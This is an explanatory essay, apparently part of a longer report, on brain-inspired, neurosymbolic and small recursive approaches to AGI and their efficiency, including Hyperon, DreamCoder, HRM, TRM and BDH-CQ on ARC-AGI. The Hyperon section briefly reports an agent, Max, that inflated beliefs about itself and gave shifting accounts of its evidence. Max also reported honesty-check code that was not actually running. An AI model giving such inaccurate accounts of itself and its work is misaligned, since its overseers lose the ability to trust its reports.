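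### Astera's billion dollars

George now has substantial funding to pursue such ideas. McCaleb (2026) announced in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* that George was leaving Google DeepMind to head AI research at the Astera Institute, which has committed over $1 billion to the effort over the coming decade. Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla, who worked on clone graphs with George, joined him to lead research on world models for long-range planning.

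George works alongside Doris Tsao, a neuroscientist known for discoveries about how the brain recognises faces. When Tsao joined, Astera (2025) promised more than $600 million over ten years for a neuroscience programme. Tsao guesses that the brain builds its picture of the world by combining basic elements according to rules, much as a language builds sentences from words. Fodor and Pylyshyn held a similar view of thought. The plan is to record from very many neurons, work out the elements, and then write new combinations into the brain to see whether they produce the expected representation. If they do, that would be much stronger evidence than a correlation between activity in some brain area and what an animal sees.

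McCaleb's case for the programme combines the necessity thesis with a softer version of the efficiency thesis. McCaleb argues that current systems lack basic abilities, such as learning continually and keeping to a goal over a long series of actions, and that brain research could lead to more efficient systems. So far Astera has a list of questions, and its *Neuro-AI* proposes to measure progress on tasks where people still do much better than the best AI. That is the right sort of test for the necessity thesis, although AI may soon catch up on any given task.

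### A sense of direction

A map can also help by showing which way to go. In *Local prediction-learning in high-dimensional spaces enables neural networks to plan*, Stöckl, Yang and Maass (2024) described a network that learns to place situations in an abstract space so that each action corresponds to a move in a fixed direction. In *Neural sampling from cognitive maps enables goal-directed imagination and planning*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) turned this network into a planner that can generate many routes to a goal.

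In the simplest case, a flat grid, the planner might start at (1, 1) with a goal at (4, 2), a difference of (3, 1). It scores each action by how far the action points along that difference. A step east, (1, 0), scores 3, a step north, (0, 1), scores 1, and a step west scores −3. The planner picks east, simulates the move to (2, 1) and scores the actions again. If it adds random noise to the scores, it will sometimes go north first and find a different route. The real network does the same in a space with as many as 1,000 dimensions, and rules out actions that aren't available. It learns the effect of each action from its prediction errors, with a rule that uses only local signals.

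Lin and colleagues tested the planner on three kinds of task. In a simulated arena, it planned routes around obstacles and through a quarter of the floor that it had never visited. On random networks of 32 points, it learned from 200 random walks and then mostly found routes of the shortest possible length, at least when there was little noise. The hardest task was to break a silhouette down into the small building blocks that formed it. After training on five-block silhouettes, the planner solved new eight-block ones almost every time, given a few attempts. A reinforcement learning program and a conventional planner did substantially worse with fewer than 20 attempts.

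The silhouette result depends partly on help from the programmers. They added a rule that favours removing blocks from exposed edges, where there are fewer ways to go wrong, and the planner does substantially better with it. They also let the planner check at every simulated step which blocks would fit.

It's also uncertain how efficient the planner is. On the networks of points, it visited far fewer points than three standard search algorithms before producing a route, and it could switch to a new goal without delay. But the standard algorithms always found the best set of routes, while the planner's routes became somewhat worse on large networks. The amount of computation per visit also differs. With about 1,000 dimensions and roughly 110 possible moves, the planner needs around 110,000 multiplications to score its options once, whereas an ordinary search could cover the entire 32-point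 network by following each of the 110 links once. The planner might still be more efficient on chips that do all those multiplications at the same time, which is the kind of hardware Lin and colleagues have in mind.

The planner's sense of direction can also mislead it. If the goal is behind a U-shaped wall, the planner heads into the U and may need a lot of noise to get out. Neuroscience News' *Brain-Inspired AI Uses Cognitive Maps* reports that the researchers don't aim to compete with LLMs, and quotes Wolfgang Maass, the senior researcher, as saying that the work is at "a relatively early stage". That seems fair, though the paper does show that flexible planning in small, well-defined worlds doesn't require a deep network.

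### LeCun's alternative

Yann LeCun agrees that AI needs a world model, but wants it to come from ordinary deep learning, with no list of objects or places supplied in advance. In his joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), one network, the encoder, turns a piece of video into a list of numbers called an embedding. Another network sees the embedding of one part of the video and predicts the embedding of a part that is hidden from it. Training reduces the distance between the two:

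loss = distance between [predicted embedding of the hidden part] and [actual embedding of the hidden part]

JEPA predicts embeddings instead of pixels because most pixels aren't worth predicting. Nobody can predict how each leaf on a tree will move in the wind, and a network trained to do so will waste much of its capacity. An encoder can leave out such details, but it could also leave out everything by giving every video the same embedding. The predictions would then always be perfect and the model useless. Much of the research on JEPA has gone into preventing this collapse, for example by penalising embeddings that don't spread out.

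In June 2025 Meta released V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of internet video. The researchers then trained a predictor on 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm to predict the effects of the arm's movements. To plan, the system predicts the results of different movements and picks those whose predicted embedding is closest to the embedding of a photograph of the goal. This works much like the planner's sense of direction, in a space that the network learned from video. In two laboratories new to the system, and with photographs of the intermediate stages to guide it, the arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials. With a box, the success rate was 65%.

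LeCun has since founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company that raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to build world models. That month, LeCun and colleagues also published *LeWorldModel*, a much smaller JEPA with around 15 million parameters. It learns directly from images, trains in a few hours on a single GPU, and is competitive with larger models on a range of simulated control tasks.

V-JEPA 2 needed vastly more experience than AXIOM's 10,000 frames, but it works with real kitchenware and camera images rather than coloured rectangles. *LeWorldModel* is harder to reconcile with the view that explicit objects are the key to efficient learning, because it also learns efficiently and has no built-in concept of an object.

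### The bitter lesson

The usual objection to projects like AXIOM comes from Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI and found the same pattern in one field after another. Researchers built their own understanding of chess, speech or vision into their programs. This was satisfying and helped at first, but then progress slowed, and a more general method that could use more computation overtook their programs. For example, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied mainly on massive search, which dismayed people who had tried to capture how masters think. Sutton concluded that researchers should give programs methods for making discoveries rather than build in what people have already discovered.

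Convolutional networks for image recognition have a built-in assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in a picture. Vision transformers mostly lack this assumption, which put them at a disadvantage only when training data was limited. In 2020 Google researchers found that transformers did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks when both trained on about a million images, and better when both trained on hundreds of millions.

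AXIOM shows signs of the same pattern. In one version, the programmers set the distance at which objects affect each other instead of having AXIOM learn it. This version scored higher in nine of the ten games, but someone had to tune the distance separately for each game. DreamerV3, which AXIOM beat easily at Hunt, has learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without human examples, after far more than 10,000 steps of practice.

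The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within days. Sutton had cited convolutional networks as an example of general methods winning, and Brooks pointed out that their central assumption was a product of human ingenuity. That assumption served the field well for about three decades. An assumption that holds nearly everywhere can be worth building in for a long time, even if a big enough network could eventually learn it. For any robot, the assumption that things exist in three-dimensional space probably meets that standard, but the assumption that each thing has only one colour does not.

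Another reply is that Sutton's argument applies when computation and data keep growing, and sometimes they can't. A robot in a stranger's house may have ten minutes to learn how a door works. AXIOM's results are relevant there, and *The Bitter Lesson* is a weak objection. But this reply defends built-in object models only as useful where data or computation is limited, and the efficiency thesis claims far more. To support that thesis, a built-in model of objects would have to keep reducing the experience a machine needs when the world contains shadows, crowds and running water, and, as with Monty, in abstract subjects too.

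Sutton could hardly complain about a version of AXIOM that found its own assumptions, but the search would add to the cost.

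## Can symbols and programs supply what statistics lacks?

AXIOM's programmers supplied its assumptions about objects by hand. A machine that found such assumptions itself would need a way to express them, such as a computer program. Program synthesis is the search for an explicit program that explains examples or solves a task. Researchers call a system neurosymbolic if it combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs.

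Older symbolic AI relied on people to write the rules. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, an article reprinted from *Nature*, describes Cyc, a project that Doug Lenat started in 1984 to spell out common sense. If Cyc contains the rules that people love their children and that seeing someone you love makes you smile, it can work out that seeing your child would make you smile. Cyc now holds more than 25 million such statements. But common sense is full of exceptions, such as parents who don't love their children. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling calls turning common sense into mathematics "almost surely a bad idea". A system that learned its own programs might do better.

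### Learning a character from one example

The best-known system of this kind is Bayesian program learning (BPL), from 2015. Its designers compare it with later methods in *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019). Omniglot is a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. In the main test, a person or program sees one character from an unfamiliar alphabet and must find another drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet.

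BPL treats a character as a short program for moving a pen. The program specifies how many strokes to make, the shape of each one and where it joins the others. Given an image, BPL looks for the programs most likely to have produced it, using Bayes' rule (∝ means "is proportional to"):

probability of program given image ∝ probability of image given program × probability of program

Suppose the new character looks like a plus sign. One program draws a vertical stroke and then a horizontal stroke across its middle. Another draws four short strokes that meet at a point. Both fit the image equally well, so the choice depends on how probable each program was beforehand. BPL learned these probabilities from recordings of people drawing 964 other characters. If the two-stroke program was 100 times as probable as the other beforehand, it is still 100 times as probable after BPL processes the image.

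The chosen program also determines what else counts as the same character. BPL has learned from the recordings how much people's strokes vary in length and slant. A tilted plus sign with one long arm is therefore a good match, but a T is not, because its strokes join in the wrong place. One example is enough because BPL has already learned how handwriting varies and uses the example only to pick a program.

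People choose the wrong character at most 4.5% of the time. These are the error rates for BPL and two kinds of network, one of them (the prototypical network) designed for learning from single examples:

| Method | Trained on 30 alphabets | Trained on 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% | about 4% |
| Simple convolutional network | 13.5% | 23.2% |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | about 30% |

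Networks have since caught up on this test. *Local Contrast Learning* (2018) reports one with a 1.1% error rate after training on the same 964 characters. Lake and colleagues list another with a 1.5% error rate, though its developers had enlarged the training set by rotating and distorting the characters. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) still credits BPL with the record among methods that don't enlarge the training set. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 result unless that network was also trained on an enlarged set.

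BPL can also use what it learns to generate characters. When it drew new examples of a character it had seen once, judges could tell its drawings from people's only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When it created new characters in the style of an alphabet, judges were right 49% of the time. According to Lake and colleagues, by 2019 no one had tried a newer method on all five of the tasks they had set.

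BPL is good evidence that a system can learn a lot from one example if it has the right kind of program to look for. But its designers chose that kind of program, and programs built from pen strokes don't help in recognising a face. Like AXIOM, BPL is also statistical in the ordinary sense.

### The cost of finding a program

Handwriting needs only short programs. For longer ones, the number of candidates grows exponentially. If a programmer can choose from 20 functions at each step, there are 20 × 20 = 400 programs with two steps, and 20^n with n steps. In one of the comparisons that Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, ran, a simple search tested up to 400 million programs in 24 hours. At that rate, trying every candidate would take this long:

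| Steps in the program | Candidates | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2 million | 12 minutes |
| 10 | 10 trillion | 70 years |
| 20 | 10^26 | 700 trillion years |

Faster computers barely help. One that was a thousand times as fast could search only about two steps further in the same time.

Gradient descent avoids this problem because the slope of the loss shows which way to move every weight. A program has no such slope, and the size of its error doesn't show which symbol to change. Changing a plus sign to a multiplication sign can make a nearly correct program useless.

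A search can still become manageable if the programs get shorter or each step has fewer choices. Suppose adding 20 more powerful functions to the original 20 shortens a ten-step program to five steps. Each step now has 40 choices, but there are only about 100 million possible programs (40^5), a hundred-thousandth of the original number. If a neural network can then pick out the five most promising functions at each step, 3,125 candidates (5^5) remain.

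### How DreamCoder learns

DreamCoder uses both methods. It starts with a small library of functions and 100 to 200 practice tasks, each with a few examples, and repeats three stages:

1. **Solving.** For each task, a neural network looks at the examples and estimates which functions are likely to be useful. DreamCoder tests programs in order of probability and keeps up to five that work.
2. **Abstracting.** It rewrites those programs in equivalent forms to find pieces they share. "Double every number in the list" and "subtract one from every number in the list" both contain "do something to every number in the list". DreamCoder adds such a piece to the library if this makes the library and the rewritten programs shorter in total.
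3. **Training the guide.** It assembles random programs from the library, runs them to create new problems, and solves those problems. The network then trains on a mixture of these solutions and solutions to the real tasks, because the real tasks alone are too few.

In one run, DreamCoder learned to filter a list, then used that to find the largest number, then the *n*th largest, and finally to sort the list by taking the largest, the second largest and so on. With the learned library, the sorting program needed five function calls, and DreamCoder found it in under ten minutes. Written in the original functions, the same program has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it by brute force would take more than 10^72 years.

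On 108 text-editing problems, such as turning "Grace Hopper" into "G.H.", DreamCoder solved 3.7% within ten minutes each before learning and 79.6% afterwards. In another test, it started with arithmetic and basic list operations and received numerical examples of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities. It worked out 93% of these laws and identities after inventing much of vector algebra. Removing either the library learning or the trained guide worsened its results in the main comparisons.

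Training DreamCoder typically took about a day on 20 to 100 ordinary processors, a tiny fraction of the computation used to train an LLM, but the tasks were also tiny. Starting from a few functions of the 1959 programming language Lisp, it took about five days on 64 processors to learn 20 exercises of the sort found in an introductory programming course. The researchers also chose the starting functions and a suitable network for each subject. They presented each physical law as a separate, clean set of numbers, whereas a child has to work out what the problems are from messy experience.

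Other hybrids also need less data or energy on narrow tasks. In the article that Scientific American reprinted, Jiayuan Mao, who worked with Kaelbling, says that a pure neural network needs 700,000 examples to answer questions about the positions of coloured objects with 99% accuracy. Her system, which recognises the objects with a neural network and reasons about them with a symbolic program, needs a tenth as many. Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes a study in which a symbolic planner with learned components solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle 95% of the time, against 34% for a neural model, and used nearly a hundred times less energy. Marcus notes that the planner was purpose-built, which is the main reason not to extrapolate from the result.

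Pure program search can be very cheap. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without a neural network, at $0.000035 per puzzle. Case and Danger don't think the field should return to purely symbolic AI, and their best score, 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, came from combining their program with a neural one.

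LLMs have become powerful guides for program search because they have learned from human code which functions people use in which situations. *Is Program Synthesis Soluble in Large Language Models* (2026), from the programming languages conference POPL, describes the field as fundamentally changed by LLMs. They shorten the search, but training them first takes a lot of computation.

### Ndea

Chollet, the creator of ARC-AGI, founded Ndea with Mike Knoop to build AGI through program synthesis. The start-up investor Y Combinator lists it as founded in 2024, with 15 people. Its original plan was close to DreamCoder's, with a growing library of reusable functions and a network to guide the search. When Ndea launched in January 2025, The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI* reported that the company considered program synthesis and deep learning equally important.

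Chollet has since described a more radical aim. In a March 2026 interview that Summify summarises, he proposed to replace neural networks with the most concise symbolic models that explain the data. The principle behind this, minimum description length, is to minimise a sum:

total length = length of the program + length of the corrections it needs

A list of the first thousand even numbers with three typing errors can be described as "count up in twos" plus three corrections, which is far shorter than the list. A program that also generated the errors by rule would have to be longer, so a preference for shorter descriptions discourages a learner from treating accidents as rules.

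Chollet expects such models to need much less training data, run more efficiently and generalise better. DreamCoder, which also favours short programs, gives some reason to hope so. But Ndea would need a way to find these programs. Chollet calls this "symbolic descent", and it would have to work without the slopes that gradient descent relies on. Ndea doesn't seem to have published a working system or any results yet.

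LLMs have also weakened the case that they need replacing. Chollet's newest test, ARC-AGI-3, presents unfamiliar games without instructions. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that he said in spring 2026 that the best models scored below 1% and that a rapid rise would be real progress towards AGI. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard version by September.

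### Hyperon

Ben Goertzel coined the term AGI in 2002 with Shane Legg and Peter Voss. His Hyperon project keeps facts, goals and programs in one large network of nodes and links, the Atomspace. As *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) explains, a program in Hyperon's language, MeTTa, is part of this network. A program can therefore inspect and rewrite another program, or itself, the same way it would update a fact.

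Goertzel doubts that any single learning rule will be enough. *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* lists the parts of his proposed mind, including logic for uncertain beliefs, program search that imitates evolution, predictive coding and a system for rationing attention. He plans to add one part at a time to a group of AI agents, measure whether it helps, and have the agents do much of the programming.

In 2026 Hyperon produced its first agent that outsiders could easily talk to. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel describes it as ordinary LLMs with a thin layer of symbolic memory and reasoning. He also recounts a conversation about honesty with an agent called Max. Max read a mathematical paper Goertzel had written with help from LLMs, and objected that an agent can't correct dishonest beliefs it can't detect. Max cited an earlier check in which five of its seven beliefs about itself were inflated,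 and only a colleague's questions had exposed this. Goertzel agreed and revised the paper.

The objection was a good one, but the conversation is weak evidence for Hyperon. An LLM with a file of notes might have raised the same point, and Goertzel doesn't compare the two. Max's evidence also changed. Max later reported that the colleague had caught two inflated beliefs, and used that number to estimate a quantity in the revised theorem. Days later, Max reported that it had written code for the honesty checks but that the code wasn't running in its main loop.

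Goertzel calls Max "totally not human-level AGI yet", and in August 2026 he wrote that his team still lacked the set of tests its plan depends on. He also describes the idea that each improvement will speed up the next as a hypothesis still to be demonstrated. Shapira reports in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* that Goertzel still expects AGI by 2029.

### Aigo

Voss's company, Aigo, makes the strongest claims about efficiency. Its design is called Integrated Neuro-Symbolic Architecture (INSA). Voss claims that this kind of AI needs a million times less initial training data than an LLM and many orders of magnitude less computation, and that INSA has solved the main technical problems. His strict definition of AGI, in *LLMs are not the Path to AGI*, requires a system to learn by itself, in real time, to reliably do any mental task that a competent person can, including making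 discoveries.

Voss offers no measurements to support these figures. The factor of a million seems to come from comparing the 10 trillion words used to train an LLM with the few million from which, he says, a child can learn language and reasoning. A machine that learned as efficiently as a child would achieve that saving, but the comparison isn't evidence that Aigo has built one.

*Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (Voss and Jovanović, 2023) lists the abilities an AGI would need but reports no experiments. Voss and Jovanović distrust existing benchmarks because an early AGI would do badly on them. That is reasonable, since a system could be good at learning and still know too little to pass. But Voss's company, Aigo, could teach its system and an LLM the same unfamiliar subject, a page at a time, and publish how quickly each improved.

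Voss's best argument against LLMs is that their mistakes add up over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete eight steps without a mistake only 66% of the time (0.95^8). This assumes that nothing catches the mistakes. If a program checks each step, the model gets up to three attempts, and its errors are independent, the chance of failing a step falls to 0.05^3, or 1 in 8,000. The model then completes all eight steps 99.9% of the time. Adding a checker is much easier than building a new kind of AI, at least for tasks where a program can recognise a mistake.

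### Who was right about LLMs with tools?

Gary Marcus sees the success of such combinations as a victory for the approach he has advocated for 25 years. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he applies the term "neurosymbolic" to Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, DeepMind's mathematics systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, and any LLM that runs code. Claude Code's leaked source code includes a 3,167-line file with 486 branch points, much of it if–then rules. Marcus concludes that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

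The leak doesn't show that. Almost all software contains if–then rules, and rules for running an agent don't specify how to fix a particular bug. To find out what made Claude Code better, someone would have to run an old model with the new software and a new model with the old software, and Marcus cites no such comparison.

Others reply that the learned part makes the discoveries. The 2026 proofs support them, because Lean had been able to check proofs for years, but the new ideas came from LLMs and the mathematicians working with them. On Hacker News, one critic accused Marcus of retreating from the claim that LLMs are the wrong approach to the much weaker claim that they benefit from a code interpreter. A defender quoted a 2018 paper in which Marcus had already called deep learning "one tool among many". The defender is right that Marcus has long wanted a combination, but a general-purpose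 LLM that calls a calculator is much less than the built-in symbolic structure he has argued for.

Symbolic tools can also help a network learn, which gives Marcus a good answer to the point about discovery. AlphaGeometry's network, for example, trained on problems that a symbolic system had generated. Reinforcement learning can use a proof checker's results as rewards, so some of the network's skill may exist only because the checker was used in training.

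Part of the disagreement is over what counts as symbolic. Richard Sutton told *Nature*, in the article Scientific American reprinted, that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". But Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* names search as one of the two general methods that keep improving with more computation, and the *Nature* article presents AlphaGo, which searches a tree of possible moves, as a mixture of neural and symbolic AI. Sutton objects to knowledge that people put in by hand, and a proof checker contains very little such knowledge about any particular theorem.

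Yann LeCun has called neurosymbolic methods "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn. The difficulty is real, because gradient descent can't calculate a slope through an ordinary program, but reinforcement learning avoids it by using only a score for the program's result. In January 2026 LeCun joined a company working on reasoning and world models. Marcus took this as a conversion in *Yann LeCun, longtime critic of neurosymbolic approaches, changes teams*, though he said only that it "sounds like" a neurosymbolic company.

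If general intelligence needs symbols only as tools, the necessity thesis is true but hardly challenges current methods, since developers gave LLMs those tools years ago. The thesis is a serious challenge only if the learner itself needs symbolic structure that training can't produce, and the success of LLMs with tools is evidence against that.

Tools save computation. Brooker (2025) estimates that an LLM with a simple tool can do a counting task with about a millionth of the computation a better LLM would need to do it alone. But the LLM still has to understand the request and choose the tool, and learning to do that took a full-sized training run. DreamCoder and Mao's system also made learning more efficient, but only on problems whose basic parts their designers had already identified.

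## Do small brain-inspired networks reason at lower cost?

DreamCoder learned with little computation by searching for explicit programs. Other researchers hope that a small, brain-inspired neural network could work out rules with just as little computation. They often test such networks on Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles, which measure how well a system infers new rules from a few examples.

### The puzzles

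Each ARC-AGI puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. In a puzzle that Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026) reproduce in *BDH-CQ*, the input has two panels with a grey line between them. Here is an example of the same kind:

| Left panel | Right panel | Output |
|---|---|---|
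| ■ □ ■ | □ ■ ■ | □ □ ■ |
| ■ ■ □ | ■ □ □ | ■ □ □ |
| □ ■ □ | □ ■ ■ | □ ■ □ |

The output marks the cells that are black in both panels. A single example might fit several rules, but the other examples exclude most of them. The solver gets two attempts at each new grid, and an attempt fails if any cell is wrong.

ARC-AGI-1 dates from 2019. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format but harder rules. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Its scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because they also depend on how many actions the player takes. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level, which has a maximum of 1:

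score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

An AI that takes 40 actions where a good human player takes 20 therefore scores 25%.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, listed these top scores in November 2026:

| Version | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 98.5% | GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Fable 5.2 and others |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 95.8% | GPT-6.2 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 100% | GPT-6.2 |

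The ARC-AGI-3 scores depend heavily on the software around the model. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra got its 62.7% when it could keep only its own notes, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. The first run cost about $26,000 and the second about $19,000. In a run with the second setup, Astra took fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The organization doesn't count Astra as AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

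High scores on the older versions of ARC-AGI no longer require an expensive model. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, solved 89.0% of ARC-AGI-1 at 2 cents a puzzle and 61.4% of ARC-AGI-2 at 4 cents, according to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*. The winner of ARC Prize's 2025 contest scored only 24% on ARC-AGI-2, at 20 cents a puzzle (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). The 2026 winner scored 91.25% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

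### A slow module and a fast one

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced a network (HRM) with only 27 million parameters, a fifteen-thousandth as many as Llama 3.1 405B. Sapient, a research lab in Singapore, based it on the idea that different levels of the brain work at different speeds. HRM has a slow module, meant for planning, and a fast one, meant for details. Unlike an LLM that writes out its reasoning, it does all its intermediate work in lists of numbers that never become words. Researchers call this latent reasoning. It works like this:

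1. HRM turns the puzzle into numbers.
2. The fast module updates its state twice, using the puzzle and the slow module's current state.
3. The slow module updates its state once, using the fast module's result.
4. HRM repeats steps 2 and 3, then produces an answer.
5. It starts another round from the states it has reached, and can refine its answer in this way for up to 16 rounds.

Each module has four layers and each round has six module updates, so information passes through 24 layers in one round and 384 in all 16. During training, HRM learns from its error after every round. To save memory, backpropagation covers only the last two updates in a round. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, describes this shortcut as more biologically plausible than sending the error back through every update.

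Sapient reported that its model HRM scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 after training on only about 1,000 examples. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* explains that these examples were 960 puzzles, and that HRM trained on up to 1,000 rotated, flipped or recoloured versions of each, or nearly a million in total. The training data included the worked examples from the 400 puzzles in the test, but not the test answers.

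HRM needed those examples in training because it isn't given them when it solves a puzzle. It receives only the new grid and a code number for the puzzle, so it must already have learned which rule goes with that number. It can't attempt a puzzle it hasn't trained on. ARC Prize compares this to program synthesis, with each puzzle's program stored in the network's weights rather than written as code. HRM was also expensive to test because each run had to include the training. A run on 100 hidden puzzles cost $148.50, or $1.48 a puzzle.

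### What did the work?

HRM solved 32% of those hidden puzzles, which ARC Prize considered impressive for its size. It solved 2% of ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize then ran an ablation, which means removing or replacing one part of a system at a time to see how much the result depends on it. In the main comparison, an ordinary transformer of the same size took the place of the two modules, and everything else stayed the same. These are approximate scores on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, partly from Jolicoeur-Martineau's account of the results:

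| | One round | Repeated refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | about 19% | 36% |
| HRM | 19% | 39% |

Refinement roughly doubled the score with either network. HRM, which has the brain-like hierarchy, scored about three points higher than the transformer. The hierarchy may not explain that difference, because HRM used more computation and nobody had tuned the transformer for the task.

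Refinement mattered mostly during training. A network trained with 16 rounds of refinement scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single round, even when both used only one round to answer. Training on other puzzles mattered less. When ARC Prize trained HRM only on the worked examples from the test puzzles, it still scored 31%.

Konstantin Schürholt of Chollet's company, Ndea, led this work. Ndea has a rival approach to promote, but ARC Prize published the code, so Sapient can check the results.

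Repeated refinement is brain-like too, as Sapient could fairly point out, since the cortex is full of feedback connections. But engineers had already put a similar loop around a transformer in 2018, in a design called the Universal Transformer. If the loop is what makes HRM work, its resemblance to the brain is only a reason to favor an idea that engineers already had.

It's also doubtful that HRM plans the way its design suggests. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) found that HRM tends to stay in the first stable state it reaches, even when that state is a wrong answer. Such failures are hard to diagnose because, as *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) notes, latent reasoning leaves no written steps to inspect.

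### A smaller network without the hierarchy

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, dropped HRM's hierarchy in her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which uses a single two-layer network. It keeps a current answer and a set of working notes, both as lists of numbers. It updates the notes six times, uses them to update the answer once, and repeats the process. She interprets HRM's "slow planner" as merely holding the current answer.

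With 7 million parameters, TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, against 40% and 5% for HRM. The difference was larger on very hard Sudokus, where Jolicoeur-Martineau also tested what each change contributed:

| Version | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% |
| TRM | 87.4% |
| TRM with two separate networks, as in HRM | 82.4% |
| TRM with only as many updates per round as HRM | 73.7% |
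| TRM with HRM's backpropagation shortcut | 56.5% |

TRM lost nearly all of its advantage when it used the shortcut. In this case, a less brain-like learning method that used more backpropagation worked far better.

Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) found in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* that a substantial part of TRM's ARC-AGI score comes from solving many altered versions of each puzzle and taking a majority vote.

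Transformers without any brain-inspired parts have since matched or beaten both models. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer trained from scratch in an hour and a half on a consumer gaming GPU, with the whole run costing 67 cents. Like HRM, the model trained on the worked examples from the test puzzles.

Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a transformer with 75 million parameters and a design that builds in the two-dimensional layout of the puzzle grids. Training it and solving the 400 public puzzles took a little over four hours on one H100. Even at the chip's peak speed, that is about 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a two-millionth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The same model solved about 17% of ARC-AGI-2. So a network can reason about a narrow family of puzzles with very little computation, whether or not it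 resembles a brain.

### Connections that strengthen during use

In 2025 the company Pathway introduced Dragon Hatchling (BDH), a network whose memory consists of connections that change as it reads. Its designers, Engdahl and colleagues, call it "brain-inspired but not brain-imitative". They say it borrows from the brain local interactions, few units active at once, a memory that persists, and continual adjustment. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* makes a stronger claim than they do, describing BDH as an accurate simulation of how neurons connect and strengthen during learning.

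Suppose the first example in a puzzle turns red squares blue. The unit for red in the input and the unit for blue in the output are active together, so the connection between them gets stronger, as in Hebb's rule. When the new grid contains red, that connection activates blue. In the simplest version, the memory is a running sum:

new memory = old memory + associations from the latest example

Linear attention works the same way, as Engdahl and colleagues acknowledge. It is a version of the mechanism that transformers use to relate tokens to one another, but it needs less computation. The same sum can therefore be seen as a model of synapses or as a variant of a transformer. The trained weights stay fixed while BDH solves a puzzle, so the changing connections serve the same purpose as an LLM's context window and don't produce lasting learning.

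BDH-CQ, the successor that Pathway announced in August 2026, has 150 million parameters. It reads the examples into this memory, refines its answer over repeated rounds of latent reasoning, and then produces a grid. It improves on HRM and TRM in that it can attempt a new puzzle without training on it first. It solved 29.5% of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. It solved 27% with less refinement and 21% with even less.

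### Is it eleven times cheaper?

Pathway measured a time of 0.85 seconds per puzzle on an H200, a newer version of the H100. At $3 an hour, that costs 0.07 cents. The comparison model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at its low-effort setting, scored 34.2% at 4 cents a puzzle, 57 times the cost. OpenAI then cut Luna's price by 80%, which reduced the ratio to 11.

When OpenAI changed its prices, BDH-CQ's cost advantage shrank to a fifth of what it had been, though the computation either model used didn't necessarily change. Pathway counted only its own hardware time, whereas OpenAI's price may also cover profit and other expenses. As with FlyVision, having few parameters doesn't guarantee that a model uses little computation. At peak speed, the chip could do about 8 × 10^14 FLOP in 0.85 seconds, roughly what Llama 3.1 405B needs for a 1,000-token answer. BDH-CQ probably used less, because chips seldom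 reach their peak speed.

The paper also reports a later test in which BDH-CQ's standard setting again solved 29.5% of the puzzles, but at 0.27 cents each. On that figure, Luna would cost only about three times as much.

Luna's low-effort setting is also a weak rival. ARC Prize lists 90.7% for a version of Luna from July 30, presumably with more effort. Other systems make the comparison look quite different:

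| System | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| BDH-CQ | 29.5% (public puzzles) | 0.07 or 0.27 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low effort | 34.2% | 0.8 cents after the price cut |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 89.0% (hidden puzzles) | 2 cents |
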